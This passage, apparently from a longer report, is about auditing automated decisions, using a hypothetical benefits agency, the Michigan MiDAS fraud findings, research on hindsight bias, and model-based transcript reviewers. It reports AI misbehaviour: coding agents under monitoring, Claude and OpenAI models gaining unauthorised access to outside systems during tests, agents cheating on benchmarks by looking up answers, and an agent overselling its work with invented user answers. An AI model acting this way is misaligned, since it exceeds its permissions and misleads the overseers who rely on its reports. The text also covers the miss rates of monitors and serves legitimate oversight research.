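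Even with a thousand false flags, screening saves reviewers a lot of work. They would need about 500 hours to check the flags, or 56 hours for each serious error they found. Random sampling would take 10,000 reviews, or 5,000 hours, for each serious error.

The tenth error is harder to find because it lies among nearly 99,000 claims that nobody plans to review. To estimate how many serious errors the screener misses, the agency would have to sample those claims at random, and the rule of three applies again. If it reviewed 1,000 of them and found no serious errors, there could still be about 300 in the rest. The nine errors already found would be consistent with a screener that catches 90 percent of serious errors or one that catches 3 percent.

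The agency could plant bad decisions in the log and count how many the screener catches. This would give a precise catch rate, but only for the kinds of error its testers thought of. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes a similar weakness in adversarial training, in which testers look for inputs that make a model behave catastrophically and developers then train the model to avoid that behaviour. Users may try inputs that the testers never considered, and finding extremely rare behaviour can take a prohibitive amount of computing.

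### OpenAI's screening of coding sessions

OpenAI screens a much larger log than the agency's. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, reports that a system built on GPT-5.4 Thinking checks the sessions of OpenAI's internal coding agents. The system has access to the whole session, including tool calls and reasoning traces. Within 30 minutes of a session's end, it assigns the session a category and a severity level, and sends suspicious cases to staff. Staff see only those cases, which OpenAI presents as a way to limit human reading of private material.

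In five months the system screened tens of millions of sessions. No real conversation reached the highest level of severity, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 conversations raised alerts of moderate severity, many because OpenAI's testers had deliberately provoked bad behaviour. Members of the Safety Oversight team and the Security Incident Response and Investigation team reviewed those alerts.

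If "tens of millions" means 20 million, staff received about 1,000 moderate alerts, or one for every 20,000 sessions. A screener that wrongly flagged 1 percent of sessions would have sent them 200,000 false alerts. People can investigate every alert when there are so few, but a threshold that strict probably also misses some real cases.

Less than 0.1 percent of the traffic was outside the system's coverage, but that could still be up to 20,000 sessions in 20 million. These sessions came mainly from custom or local setups, so they were not a random sample, and an agent may well behave differently in those setups.

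OpenAI's main evidence about missed cases is that the system flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, along with others that might have gone unnoticed. This is a weak test because behaviour that a busy programmer notices and reports is probably easy for the screener to flag too. Even if there had been 30 such reports, the miss rate for these obvious cases could still be as high as 10 percent under the rule of three, and the test provides little evidence about subtle cases. OpenAI acknowledged that it can't yet measure the miss rate in real use with confidence, and that doing so will require more deliberate testing.

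The alerts did lead to improvements. In one case Tarre describes, OpenAI found that its own instructions had encouraged an agent to work around a restriction. The company rewrote the instructions, and similar incidents became less frequent but did not stop. This fix needed no retraining, and OpenAI could make it only because somebody had opened the session.

### Anthropic's search of old transcripts

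A developer can also go back through its logs when it learns of a new kind of error. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had left an isolated test environment and gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Two days later, Anthropic began searching the transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests for anything similar.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. By the day after the search began, the company had found three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The earliest dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months. Neither Anthropic nor the outside company that built the tests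 had known that the machines were connected to the internet.

Complaints would not have led Anthropic to these runs. By the time of the disclosure, it had contacted two of the three affected organisations, and neither had detected anything. Random sampling would probably have failed too, because there were only six such runs among 141,006, and a random sample of 3,000 would have had an 88 percent chance of missing them all. Anthropic acknowledged that live monitoring, or a more thorough review of the transcripts and network logs, could have exposed the problem sooner. The transcripts were available, but nobody searched them for this kind of event until another company reported one.

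The first search was also incomplete. On 9 September, Infosecurity Magazine reported, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which predated the other three. Anthropic said it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly and had relied on an AI agent for the search, but the agent missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Staff came across those transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems.

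Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed all of these. Human reviewers would have needed 4.6 million hours at half an hour per transcript. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

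The search found all four known incidents, which is encouraging, but four is a small sample. A search that catches only 47 percent of such incidents would still find all four about one time in twenty, so this result alone can't rule out a miss rate of around half. The test was also easy, because the people who designed the search already knew about those four incidents. When Anthropic tried some newer monitoring models on the three incidents from July, the models missed one.

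The transcript of the January incident was not among the original 141,006 runs, so a bigger sample of them would not have turned it up. The benefits agency could make the same mistake if it drew its sample from the records returned by a search of the log. The post room's numbered list of claims would be a better source, because it also includes claims whose records are missing or stored elsewhere.

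## How people judge a decision after the fact

A well-chosen sample is of little use if reviewers misjudge the claims in it. Reviewers know what happened after the model's decision, which helps them find mistakes but can also lead them to see mistakes where there were none.

Suppose a cook claims benefits, saying she has lost her job at a restaurant. Her employer's letter, her bank statements and the tax office's data all agree, so the agency's model pays. Four months later, an inspector discovers that she never stopped working there, and that the owner paid her in cash and wrote the letter to help her. The agency has lost money, but paying her was a good decision on the evidence it had. If one in a hundred claims with evidence like hers is false, a model that learned to refuse them would turn away 99 honest people for every fraud it stopped. Bad decisions can also have good outcomes, as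 when a model refuses a claim without checking anything and the claimant happens to be a fraudster.

### Hindsight bias and outcome bias

People who know how something turned out tend to think it was more predictable than it was. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003; first published in 1975) measured this hindsight bias using short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal. Students estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. Some read only the account, while others also read a final sentence that gave one of the outcomes as the real one. Fischhoff gave different groups different endings, so most of these students read a false one.

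On average, students who read no ending gave the British a 34 percent chance of victory, and those who read that the British had won gave them 57 percent. Across 24 such comparisons, reading an ending always raised the estimate for that outcome, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The ending also changed which facts seemed important. Students who believed the British had won put more weight on the caution that British officers had learned from early defeats. Similarly, a reviewer who knows that the cook's letter was false may find its wording suspiciously vague and forget that a hundred honest letters were just as vague.

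In a second experiment, Fischhoff told students the ending and asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. The average effect was still 9.2 points. In a third, students had to guess how other students who didn't know the ending had answered, and the effect was 8.7 points. The agency's reviewers have a similar task, since they must work out what the model could reasonably have concluded from the information it had in January.

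Attempts to repeat these experiments have had mixed results. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen, Kwan and colleagues, 2021) repeated the second of Fischhoff's experiments with 890 people and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations (0.60 times the typical spread of people's answers). *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025) repeated it with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, with an effect of only 0.12 standard deviations when all the comparisons were combined. The size of the effect in this task is therefore uncertain. The evidence for hindsight bias in general is stronger, because researchers have also found it in many other settings, including clinical diagnosis and legal judgment.

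Warning reviewers about hindsight bias probably won't help. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff's review of the field, reports that warnings have no discernible effect, but that helping people reconstruct their earlier point of view might. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* (Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler, 2022) offers some support for this. In the experiment, people who first judged an event with hindsight lowered their estimates when they then had to judge it with foresight.

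Even a reviewer who estimates the risk correctly may blame the model for a bad result, which is called outcome bias. To separate this from hindsight bias, Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, told people the odds the decision-maker had faced. Twenty students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor chose heart surgery that would relieve a man's pain and lengthen his life but killed 8 percent of patients. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died.

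Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no but still gave higher ratings to decisions that had turned out well. In another experiment, students judged a man who took a guaranteed $200 instead of an 80 percent chance of $300. They rated his choice lower if they learned that he would have won the gamble, although he couldn't have known that.

*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart surgery case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending. The decision's average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a death. Only 44 people thought that outcomes shouldn't count, and even their ratings were higher after a success. This is good evidence that outcome bias exists, although it comes from a single scenario. Nobody rated the decision without knowing how it ended, so the study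 can't show whether success raised the ratings or death lowered them.

Outcomes do have legitimate uses. As Baron and Hershey note, a bad result can fairly be taken as a sign of a bad decision when the reviewer doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. A reviewer with a full decision record has less need of that clue. People can also learn the odds in similar cases from a series of results. If 20 out of 100 claims like the cook's turned out to be false, the agency should start checking employers' letters more carefully, even if each of the 100 payments had been reasonable at the time.

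### Disagreement and the system's answer

Professionals can also disagree widely about the same file, even when nobody knows the outcome. In *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (1974), Anthony Partridge and William Eldridge gave 50 American federal judges the same reports on a set of defendants and asked what sentences they would impose. For one extortionist, the answers ranged from three years in prison to 20 years and a $65,000 fine. Reviewers would probably disagree less, because they choose only between paying, refusing and calling in an inspector, while judges at the time had very wide discretion over sentences. But if only one person reviews each claim, the verdict still depends partly on who that person is.

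Reviewers who see the system's answer first may agree with each other only because they all followed the system. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms after seeing suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists were right about 82 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46 percent of the time when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80 and 20 percent. A benefits reviewer who opens the taxi driver's file and sees "refused" at the top may likewise look for reasons to refuse him.

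Asking reviewers to record their own answer before seeing the AI's reduces its influence on them, but they can also become attached to their first answer. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues studied 19 veterinary radiologists and found that those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether or not it was right.

The legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green uses evidence of this kind to argue against relying on human oversight. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people generally can't do the oversight the policies require. He also argued that the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable and let agencies and vendors shift responsibility onto the algorithms' operators. He proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm,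 it should have to justify using one at all, show evidence that its proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review.

Some researchers accept much of the first objection but think better institutions can deal with it. In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, Johann Laux proposes designing oversight on the assumption that overseers will fail, for instance by having them decide in groups and serve limited terms. Gaube and colleagues also acknowledge that people miss errors and that oversight can introduce new biases. They argue that an overseer needs enough understanding to recognise a problem and enough control to act on it, and that oversight should be judged by whether it reduces harm.

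The first objection is weaker against a review held weeks later, because reviewers have time to check facts and can work without seeing the system's answer. The second objection remains serious, because an agency could point to its monthly review whenever anyone criticised its model, even if the reviewers kept finding the same mistakes. Reviewers would need the power to recommend withdrawing the model, and the agency would have to publish its reasons if it refused.

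### Michigan's review of fraud findings

Officials re-examined automated decisions on a large scale at Michigan's unemployment agency, and the case gives both sides some support. Between October 2013 and August 2015, the agency used a computer system called MiDAS to identify fraud and set penalties. In December 2016, Michigan Public's *State review* reported that 93 percent of the system's fraud findings were wrong.

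The figure is accurate for the cases it covers. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) reports 20,965 wrong findings out of 22,427, or 93.5 percent. But the Associated Press (2017) specified that the computer had decided these cases alone, and they were only the first ones the agency reviewed. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency published the final results the following August in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

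| Fraud findings | Cases reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone, first batch | 22,427 | 93% |
| Computer alone, final result | 40,195 | 85% |
| Started by computer, then sent to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Both kinds, final result | 62,784 | 70% |

The last percentage comes from the total of 43,928 reversals that SBAM, Michigan's small business association, reported. If the first batch is part of the final 40,195, the agency reversed only about three-quarters of the other computer-only findings, so the first batch was not typical. The final review also left out 4,955 cases that had already gone through the appeals process. The Hill's *Levin demands review of alleged fraud in Michigan’s jobless benefits program* reports that, according to the state auditor, only 8 percent of the computer's fraud findings that were appealed were upheld unchanged, but appealed cases aren't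 a typical sample.

A reversal didn't necessarily mean that the claimant had been entitled to the money. The agency said in August that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to commit fraud. A model trained only on the label "wrong" might learn that the agency owed them the benefits. Reviewers would have to judge the overpayment and the accusation of fraud separately.

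About halfway through the review of the cases that involved staff, 72 percent of reversals involved averaging a person's wages over a whole quarter, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). A worker might earn $1,000 a week for six weeks, then lose her job and claim benefits for the other seven weeks of the quarter. Averaging gives her a wage of about $462 in each of the 13 weeks, including the seven for which she truthfully reported earning nothing. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this use of averages. The Michigan agency then reversed such findings unless an employer supplied the wages for each week, which employers were often reluctant to do.

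In another 15 percent of those reversals, the agency reached a claimant and learned something new, and in 7.5 percent it used information that arrived after the first decision. Reviewers can't tell from such a reversal alone whether the first decision was careless. The agency should have telephoned the claimant before accusing her if it could, but if she was impossible to reach, the decision might have been reasonable on the evidence even though it was wrong.

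The review is strong evidence that people can find serious mistakes in old decisions, and the agency began refunding more than $20.8 million. It is weaker evidence that each new verdict was right, because the agency was re-examining its own findings under political pressure and nobody appears to have checked whether two reviewers would have reached the same conclusion. The investigators' record also supports Green, because 44 percent of the findings they had handled were still overturned. According to Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017), human involvement in those cases included contact with the claimant. Findings that involved investigators were overturned about half as often as those made by the computer alone, but the agency hadn't assigned cases to investigators at random, so their involvement may not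 explain the whole difference.

### What debriefs do for people

The best evidence that structured review improves performance comes from debriefs, in which people discuss a recent task and what they could do better. Armies call them after-action reviews. *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) combined 46 samples totaling 2,136 participants. People who had debriefs outperformed those who hadn't by 0.67 standard deviations, which the researchers estimated to be an improvement of about 25 percent. A later meta-analysis of 61 studies (Keiser and Arthur, 2021) found an average effect of 0.79 standard deviations.

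These are large effects, but the people who took part in the debriefs also did the next task. They could remember what they had been thinking, ask questions and practise a different approach. At the benefits agency, the reviewers have the discussion and the model does the next task. The debrief studies are good evidence that the reviewers would improve with practice, but only indirect evidence that a model trained on their verdicts would.

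A debrief doesn't remove hindsight bias. The paper *Complexity in simulation-based education* notes that safety experts often blame this bias for accident reports that teach less than they could. An investigator who knows where the accident happened may miss how many other things the staff had to watch at the time.

### A procedure for reviewers

These findings suggest that the agency should control what reviewers see and when they see it. For the taxi driver's claim, the review could go like this:

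1. A clerk who will not judge the claim prepares a file with the input, the retrieved documents, the tool calls and the available options. The clerk leaves out the model's action, its propensities and the appeal.
2. Three reviewers read the file separately. Each writes down what the model should have done, how confident they are, and which facts mattered most.
3. The clerk reveals the refusal. The reviewers record whether it was a reasonable choice, even if it wasn't their own.
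4. The clerk reveals that the driver appealed and won. The reviewers can add to their answers but not overwrite them. If they change their minds, they must identify the new fact and say whether the model could have obtained it.
5. The reviewers discuss the claim and write a joint verdict with reasons. Anyone who still disagrees adds a dissent, which stays in the record.

Separate judgements are valuable because independent mistakes tend to cancel out. Suppose each of the three reviewers judges 90 percent of claims correctly. If their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right on 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 97.2 percent of claims. If they all make the same mistakes, perhaps because they all read the appeal decision first, the majority will be right on only 90 percent. Real reviewers would fall between these two figures, since they share training and office habits.

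Reviewers discuss the decision after judging it separately so that they can share anything important they noticed without the most senior person's opinion shaping everyone's first reading. The dissent matters because a claim that splits the reviewers two to one is a different kind of lesson from one they all agree on. A split may also be the first sign that a rule is unclear.

Reviewers may be able to infer the outcome even when it is hidden from them. If the agency gives them only appeals, they will know that the model refused every claim. The clerk could mix appeals with randomly chosen claims and conceal where each file came from, but the documents in some claims will still reveal the outcome.

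The procedure also takes a lot of time. If each reviewer spends half an hour on a claim, three reviewers would need 4,500 hours to review 3,000 claims a month, before any discussion, while one reviewer per claim would need 1,500. The agency could use three reviewers for a random tenth of the claims and for any large or disputed refusal, and one reviewer for the rest. It could also use the random tenth to measure how often reviewers disagree, which it needs to know before it treats a single reviewer's verdict as correct. Using models as reviewers could reduce the hours people spend, but models have biases of their own.

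### When a verdict conflicts with the rule

Sometimes reviewers agree that a decision was wrong and then find that the model followed the written rule exactly. They can then change either their verdict or the rule. The philosopher Nelson Goodman described the same situation in logic in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). People justify particular inferences by showing that they follow accepted rules, and justify the rules by showing that they produce inferences people accept. When the two conflict, people may revise either. John Rawls applied the method to ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and named its end point reflective equilibrium, the state in which judgements and principles fit together after revision on both sides. He wanted people to start from considered judgements, which they make calmly and without a personal stake in the result.

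Suppose the agency's rule denies benefits to anyone who earned more than €2,000 in the latest month. The driver earned €4,100 in December, so the rule supports the refusal. The reviewers learn that he averaged €900 a month from January to November and judge the refusal wrong. They draft a new rule that applies the €2,000 limit to average monthly earnings over the whole year. The driver's average is €1,167, so he would qualify.

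They then try the new rule on other claims. A shop assistant earned €2,500 a month until she lost her job at the end of November, and earned nothing in December. Her average for the year is €2,292, so the new rule would refuse her just when she needed help. The reviewers are more confident that she should be paid than that the new rule is right, so they limit the rule to self-employed people.

The reviewers next consider a market trader who averaged €3,000 a month until November and made only €300 in December. The model had paid him, and they had marked that decision as right. But one unusually bad month is as poor a reason to pay the trader as one unusually good month is to refuse the driver, so this time they change their verdict. They also reject using a simple annual average, because the trader's business may really have collapsed.

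They settle on a rule that sends self-employed claimants to an inspector when their latest month is more than double, or less than half, the average of the previous eleven. The driver and the trader would go to an inspector, and the shop assistant would still be paid. The record should show that the model applied the old rule correctly, so that nobody mistakes a change of rule for a fault in the model. If the €2,000 limit came from a statute, the reviewers could not change it. They would have to mark the refusal as lawful and send their objection to the officials responsible for the law.

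Judgements that fit together can still be wrong. The philosopher Richard Brandt complained that the method may only reshuffle people's prejudices. Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett, in *Justification and the Psychology of Human Inductive Reasoning* (1980), gave the example of gamblers who believe that a run of losses makes a win more likely. Their rule fits their judgements about particular bets, and many would stand by both after reflection, but a run of losses doesn't change the odds. Similarly, an official who accepted Michigan's rule of averaging by quarter would have found that each accusation followed from it, and the agency gave up the practice only after another department disallowed it. Averaging over a longer period would have helped the taxi driver, but it made Michigan's claimants look like frauds, so the reviewers can't assume that a rule that works for one group will work for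 another.

In *Wide Reflective Equilibrium and Theory Acceptance in Ethics* (1979), Norman Daniels answered such objections by requiring people to also test their judgements and principles against background theories, including theories about how society works. For the agency, this would mean checking the new rule against data on how self-employed incomes vary, and asking claimants and appeal judges to criticise it. These checks make a shared prejudice easier to discover but don't guarantee that anyone will discover it. The reviewers have better reason to trust a verdict that has survived criticism from people who don't share their assumptions.

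### Past verdicts as precedents

Once the reviewers have settled the driver's case, they shouldn't have to reargue it every month. Courts avoid this by following precedent, and some researchers have proposed doing the same for AI systems. *Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes how to build a collection of judged cases that complement written principles and can serve as precedents for how a system should behave. The researchers start with questions that people might ask an AI system in some field, and experts identify the features that should affect the answer. A language model then produces variations on the cases, and members of the public judge and improve them.

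The driver's entry would include the facts, the verdict, the reasons and any dissent. Its key features would be that he was self-employed, was still working, and had earned more than four times his usual amount in his latest month. A reviewer who later had the case of a wedding photographer with one very busy June could look up the driver's case and ask whether the differences matter. Reviewers could help find the limits of the precedent by varying the facts, for example by reducing the driver's December earnings until they no longer thought he needed an inspector.

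Feng and colleagues' cases begin as questions and hypothetical variations, but the agency's would come from its log, so the agency would also know what happened after each decision. The log contains only situations that have already come up, though invented cases could cover some of the others. A repository can also preserve mistakes. If the reviewers had added the trader's claim before they changed their minds, later reviewers might have copied the wrong verdict for years. Each entry needs a date, the version of the rule used, and links to any later case that overrules it.

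## Models as reviewers, including of their own decisions

The agency's staff can review a few thousand claims a month, but a language model could read all 100,000. Its verdicts would be useful only if they were about as good as a person's, or if the agency knew how often and in what way they were wrong.

The agency could use a model to review the claims in three ways. It could use a different model, built by another company. It could use a second copy of the model that made the decisions, with the same weights but an empty prompt. Or it could return to the deciding model right after a refusal, with the whole case still in its prompt, and ask it to explain the refusal. The different model is the least likely to make the same mistake, but the deciding model has the most material to work from.

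### How a model reviewer works

*Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a reviewer that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) built to look for cheating in its tests of AI agents. The reviewer model receives a rubric, the full transcript of the test and some facts about the task, including the agent's score and the intended solution. The rubric lists known kinds of cheating, with examples of what counts and what doesn't, plus an "other" category for anything new. For each kind it finds, the reviewer returns a label, a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages. Three different models review each transcript, and CAISI reports cases where their average confidence is at least 5.

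At the benefits agency, one category might be "refused a claim while a query was unanswered". A reviewer should return that label for the taxi driver's claim and cite the line showing that the tax office never replied about January to November. If the three models gave the label confidences of 9, 6 and 3, the average would be 6 and the claim would go to a person.

The citation lets that person check the label in a minute instead of rereading the file. It also makes the label more accurate. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, note that model reviewers sometimes report content that clearly isn't in the transcript, and that they do this less when they have to cite passages. They also recommend asking for the explanation before the label. Some model reviewers miss material in the middle of long transcripts, and some continue the agent's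 task instead of judging it.

A model reviewer has an advantage over the people in the previous section because it can be copied. Fischhoff's students couldn't set aside an ending they had read, but the agency can give one copy of a model each file without the appeal and another copy the same file with it. If the second copy finds fault with far more decisions, the agency has measured the effect of hindsight on its reviewer.

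Withholding the outcome can make reviewers less reliable, though. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that its reviewers struggled to tell from the transcript alone whether an agent had succeeded, and became much more reliable when they also had the intended solution. Coding tests come with a solution, but the agency's closest equivalent is an appeal decision, which exists for only some claims and which a blind reviewer isn't supposed to see.

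### Checking the labels against people

Dubois and colleagues recommend testing a reviewer on a stratified sample that people have labelled without seeing the model's answers. One careful person is enough for a factual question, such as whether the tax office replied, but judging whether a refusal was reasonable requires several people. The sample must also include claims that the reviewer didn't flag.

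Suppose the agency's reviewer flags 2,000 of the month's 100,000 claims. People check 200 of these and confirm 120 errors, so about 1,200 of the 2,000 flags are probably right. They also check 1,000 of the 98,000 unflagged claims and find six errors, which suggests about 588 errors among all the unflagged claims. The reviewer's precision, the share of its flags that are right, is 60 percent. Its recall, the share of all errors that it flags, is 1,200 out of 1,788, or 67 percent.

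Simple agreement would hide all this. The reviewer disagrees with people on 800 false flags and 588 missed errors, so it agrees with them on 98.6 percent of claims. A program that approved every decision without reading it would agree on 98.2 percent. Krippendorff's alpha, one of the measures that Dubois and colleagues suggest for agreement between human raters, corrects for this:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

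It comes to about 0.63 for the reviewer and about zero for the program that approves everything.

Agreement percentages are more informative when the possible answers are about equally common. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023), an early and much-cited test, compared GPT-4's judgments with those of human experts on which of two chatbot answers was better. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 85 percent of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 81 percent. This is good evidence that a model can stand in for a person when judging the quality of chat, but weaker evidence that it can find a rare mistake in a long record.

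*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study by the research organisation Transluce, comes closer to what the agency would have to do. It covers 8,600 real coding agent sessions. One of its two rubrics covers overselling, where an agent's report would give a reasonable user too favourable a picture of its work. The researchers ran draft rubrics on 100 random sessions, read the cases flagged as severe, compared the results with a small set they had labelled by hand, and rewrote the rubrics. The final reviewer was Claude Opus 5. For each severe case, a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then wrote the best argument that the behaviour was absent and decided whether to keep the flag.

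The study found severe overselling in 1.8 percent of sessions in its public dataset. In one case, a tool for asking the user questions broke and returned sixteen empty answers. The agent treated each one as the user's choice and saved the invented choices in a file for other agents to follow. A model at the agency would make the same error if it got no reply from the tax office and recorded the driver's earlier earnings as checked.

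Transluce spent most of its effort removing false alarms from the severe cases, so the 1.8 percent figure is better protected against overcounting than undercounting. The researchers say that omissions were particularly hard to catch, because a reviewer has to read the whole transcript to confirm that an agent never did something. They dropped laziness from the study for similar reasons. Many of the agency's worst errors would be omissions, such as the second query to the tax office that the model never sent.

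Validation applies only to the reviewer model and rubric tested. Dubois and colleagues advise repeating it whenever the reviewer model changes. If the agency upgraded its reviewer in June and the error rate doubled, the new reviewer might just be stricter.

### What these tools have found

CAISI's reviewer found cheating that didn't show up in the scores. CAISI reports that GPT-5 succeeded in three attempts at Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, by looking up the answers online, and that another OpenAI model, o3, did so once. o4-mini passed five of 498 programming tasks with code that satisfied the tests but clearly didn't fix the problem properly. In another test, GPT-4o was supposed to crash a server by exploiting a particular software flaw, but instead sent it endless random data until it stopped responding. People confirmed every case of successful cheating that CAISI reported, but CAISI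 warns that its tool may have missed others.

Some of the faults were in CAISI's own instructions. CAISI had never told agents not to look up answers to the puzzles, and another rule forbade research that CAISI considered legitimate. After CAISI rewrote the rules, the reviewer raised fewer false alarms.

Docent, a tool from Transluce, helps people search long agent transcripts. According to Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts*, it can help find corrupted tasks, faults in the surrounding software and unexpected behaviour. Dubois and colleagues describe one such discovery in AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful requests. Error messages showed a folder path containing the word "benchmark", which revealed that the situation was a test. Someone reading only the scores would not have noticed this problem.

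The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a similar tool, Inspect Scout, with Meridian Labs. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* describes ready-made searches for refusals, for signs that a model has recognised a test, and for calls to tools that don't exist. Dubois and colleagues used Scout to find out why a model had done unexpectedly badly on hacking puzzles. They read some transcripts and found that the model sometimes declined to continue. A search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" caught a few of these refusals but missed those worded differently, so they wrote a rubric for a model reviewer.

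These results show that model reviewers can find real faults that nobody had noticed. But the results come mainly from tests and programming, where a reviewer can often check an agent's claim against a file or an error message. It is harder to judge whether one month's earnings are a fair guide to a driver's year, because the transcript doesn't contain the answer.

### Models that review their own work

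Using a copy of the deciding model is convenient, since the agency already runs it, but models tend to rate their own output too highly, a bias called self-preference. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 picked its own answers about 10 percent more often than human judges did, and that an early Claude model did so about 25 percent more often, but they had too little data to consider this conclusive. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) summarises earlier research which found that the bias is widespread and that models better at recognising their own text show more of it. The bias also grows when a model repeatedly polishes its own work, which makes the text more fluent but not necessarily more accurate.

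Measuring self-preference is difficult because a model that prefers its own answer may be right. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) raises this problem with earlier studies. One solution is to use tasks with a known answer. Another is a crossed design, the approach taken in *Who Judges Matters* (2026), in which each reviewer judges the work of several models. The agency could combine the two by collecting refusals that the appeals office had overturned, some by its own model A and some by a rival, B, and asking both models to review them. Suppose they wrongly approve these shares:

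| Reviewer | Wrong refusals by A | Wrong refusals by B |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 25% |
| Model B | 28% | 33% |

Model A approves 15 points more of its own mistakes than of B's, but its mistakes might just be harder to spot. Comparing the two reviewers on the same claims rules out that explanation. A approves 12 points more of its own mistakes than B does, and B approves 8 points more of its own than A does. Averaging the two figures cancels out any general difference in leniency, so in this example the models approve, on average, 10 points more of their own mistakes than the other reviewer does.

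That excess may come from a shared assumption rather than a preference for its own text. The model refused the driver because it treated December as typical, and a copy with the same weights will probably do so too, even if the agency disguises who made the decision. Buying a reviewer from another company helps only if the two models really differ. *Who Judges Matters* cites findings that model judges favour models from the same family and models that behave similarly.

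### Can a model correct itself?

In 2023, language models seemed mostly unable to correct their own reasoning by reviewing it. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 answer school mathematics problems, then asked it to review its answers and fix any mistakes. Its accuracy fell from 95.5 percent to 91.5 percent after one review and 89.0 percent after two, because it changed more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse. Some earlier studies had reported gains, but they had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising.

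That result is now outdated because it concerned older models that nobody had trained for the task. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) trained a Gemini model to improve on its first attempt at harder mathematics problems. Before this training, its accuracy fell from 52.6 percent on the first attempt to 41.4 percent on the second. Afterwards, its accuracy rose between attempts, from 60.0 to 64.4 percent. The training rewarded correct answers, so the model still learned from outside information.

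The same is true of *RetroAgent* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which makes reflection part of an agent's training. *RetroAgent* trained a small language model on a household simulation (ALFWorld), an online shop (WebShop) and two puzzle games. In its reflection after each attempt, the model estimates how much of the task it completed, guesses whether it succeeded, and writes a lesson for next time.

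An attempt earns a bonus reward, even if it fails, when its estimated progress φ is higher than Φ, the best average success rate so far on that task. The bonus is max(0, φ − Φ). For example, an attempt that found the right product but failed to buy it might score 0.6 against a previous best of 0.4 and earn 0.2. The lessons go into a memory, and half of the later training attempts start with relevant ones in the prompt.

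Zhang and colleagues built two versions. In one, the model is given the true outcome and an earlier attempt that ended differently before it reflects. In the other, it has to predict the outcome, and training rewards it for correct predictions on successful attempts. They compared both versions with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that scores several attempts at the same task against each other. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, with GiGPO, a stronger method that uses no reflection, in the last column.

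| Task | GRPO | Reflection, told the outcome | Trained reflection | GiGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 77.3 | 91.7 | 95.6 | 90.8 |
| WebShop | 66.9 | 78.9 | 82.3 | 72.8 |
| Sokoban | 11.2 | 32.6 | 38.3 | 21.9 |
| MineSweeper | 39.3 | 47.9 | 48.2 | 41.1 |

Trained reflection beat GRPO by 8.9 to 27.1 percentage points and GiGPO by 4.8 to 16.4 points. The GiGPO comparison is the fairer measure of what reflection adds to a good training method, though part of the lead comes from giving the model a memory.

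EvolveR, a system that reuses raw records of earlier attempts, completed 17.6 percent of the WebShop tasks. Zhang and colleagues conclude that short lessons are more useful than raw records, which contain a lot of irrelevant detail. The two systems differ in other ways, so the choice between lessons and raw records can't explain the whole gap of more than 60 points. For reflective retraining, the comparison still favours training on verdicts over training on the log.

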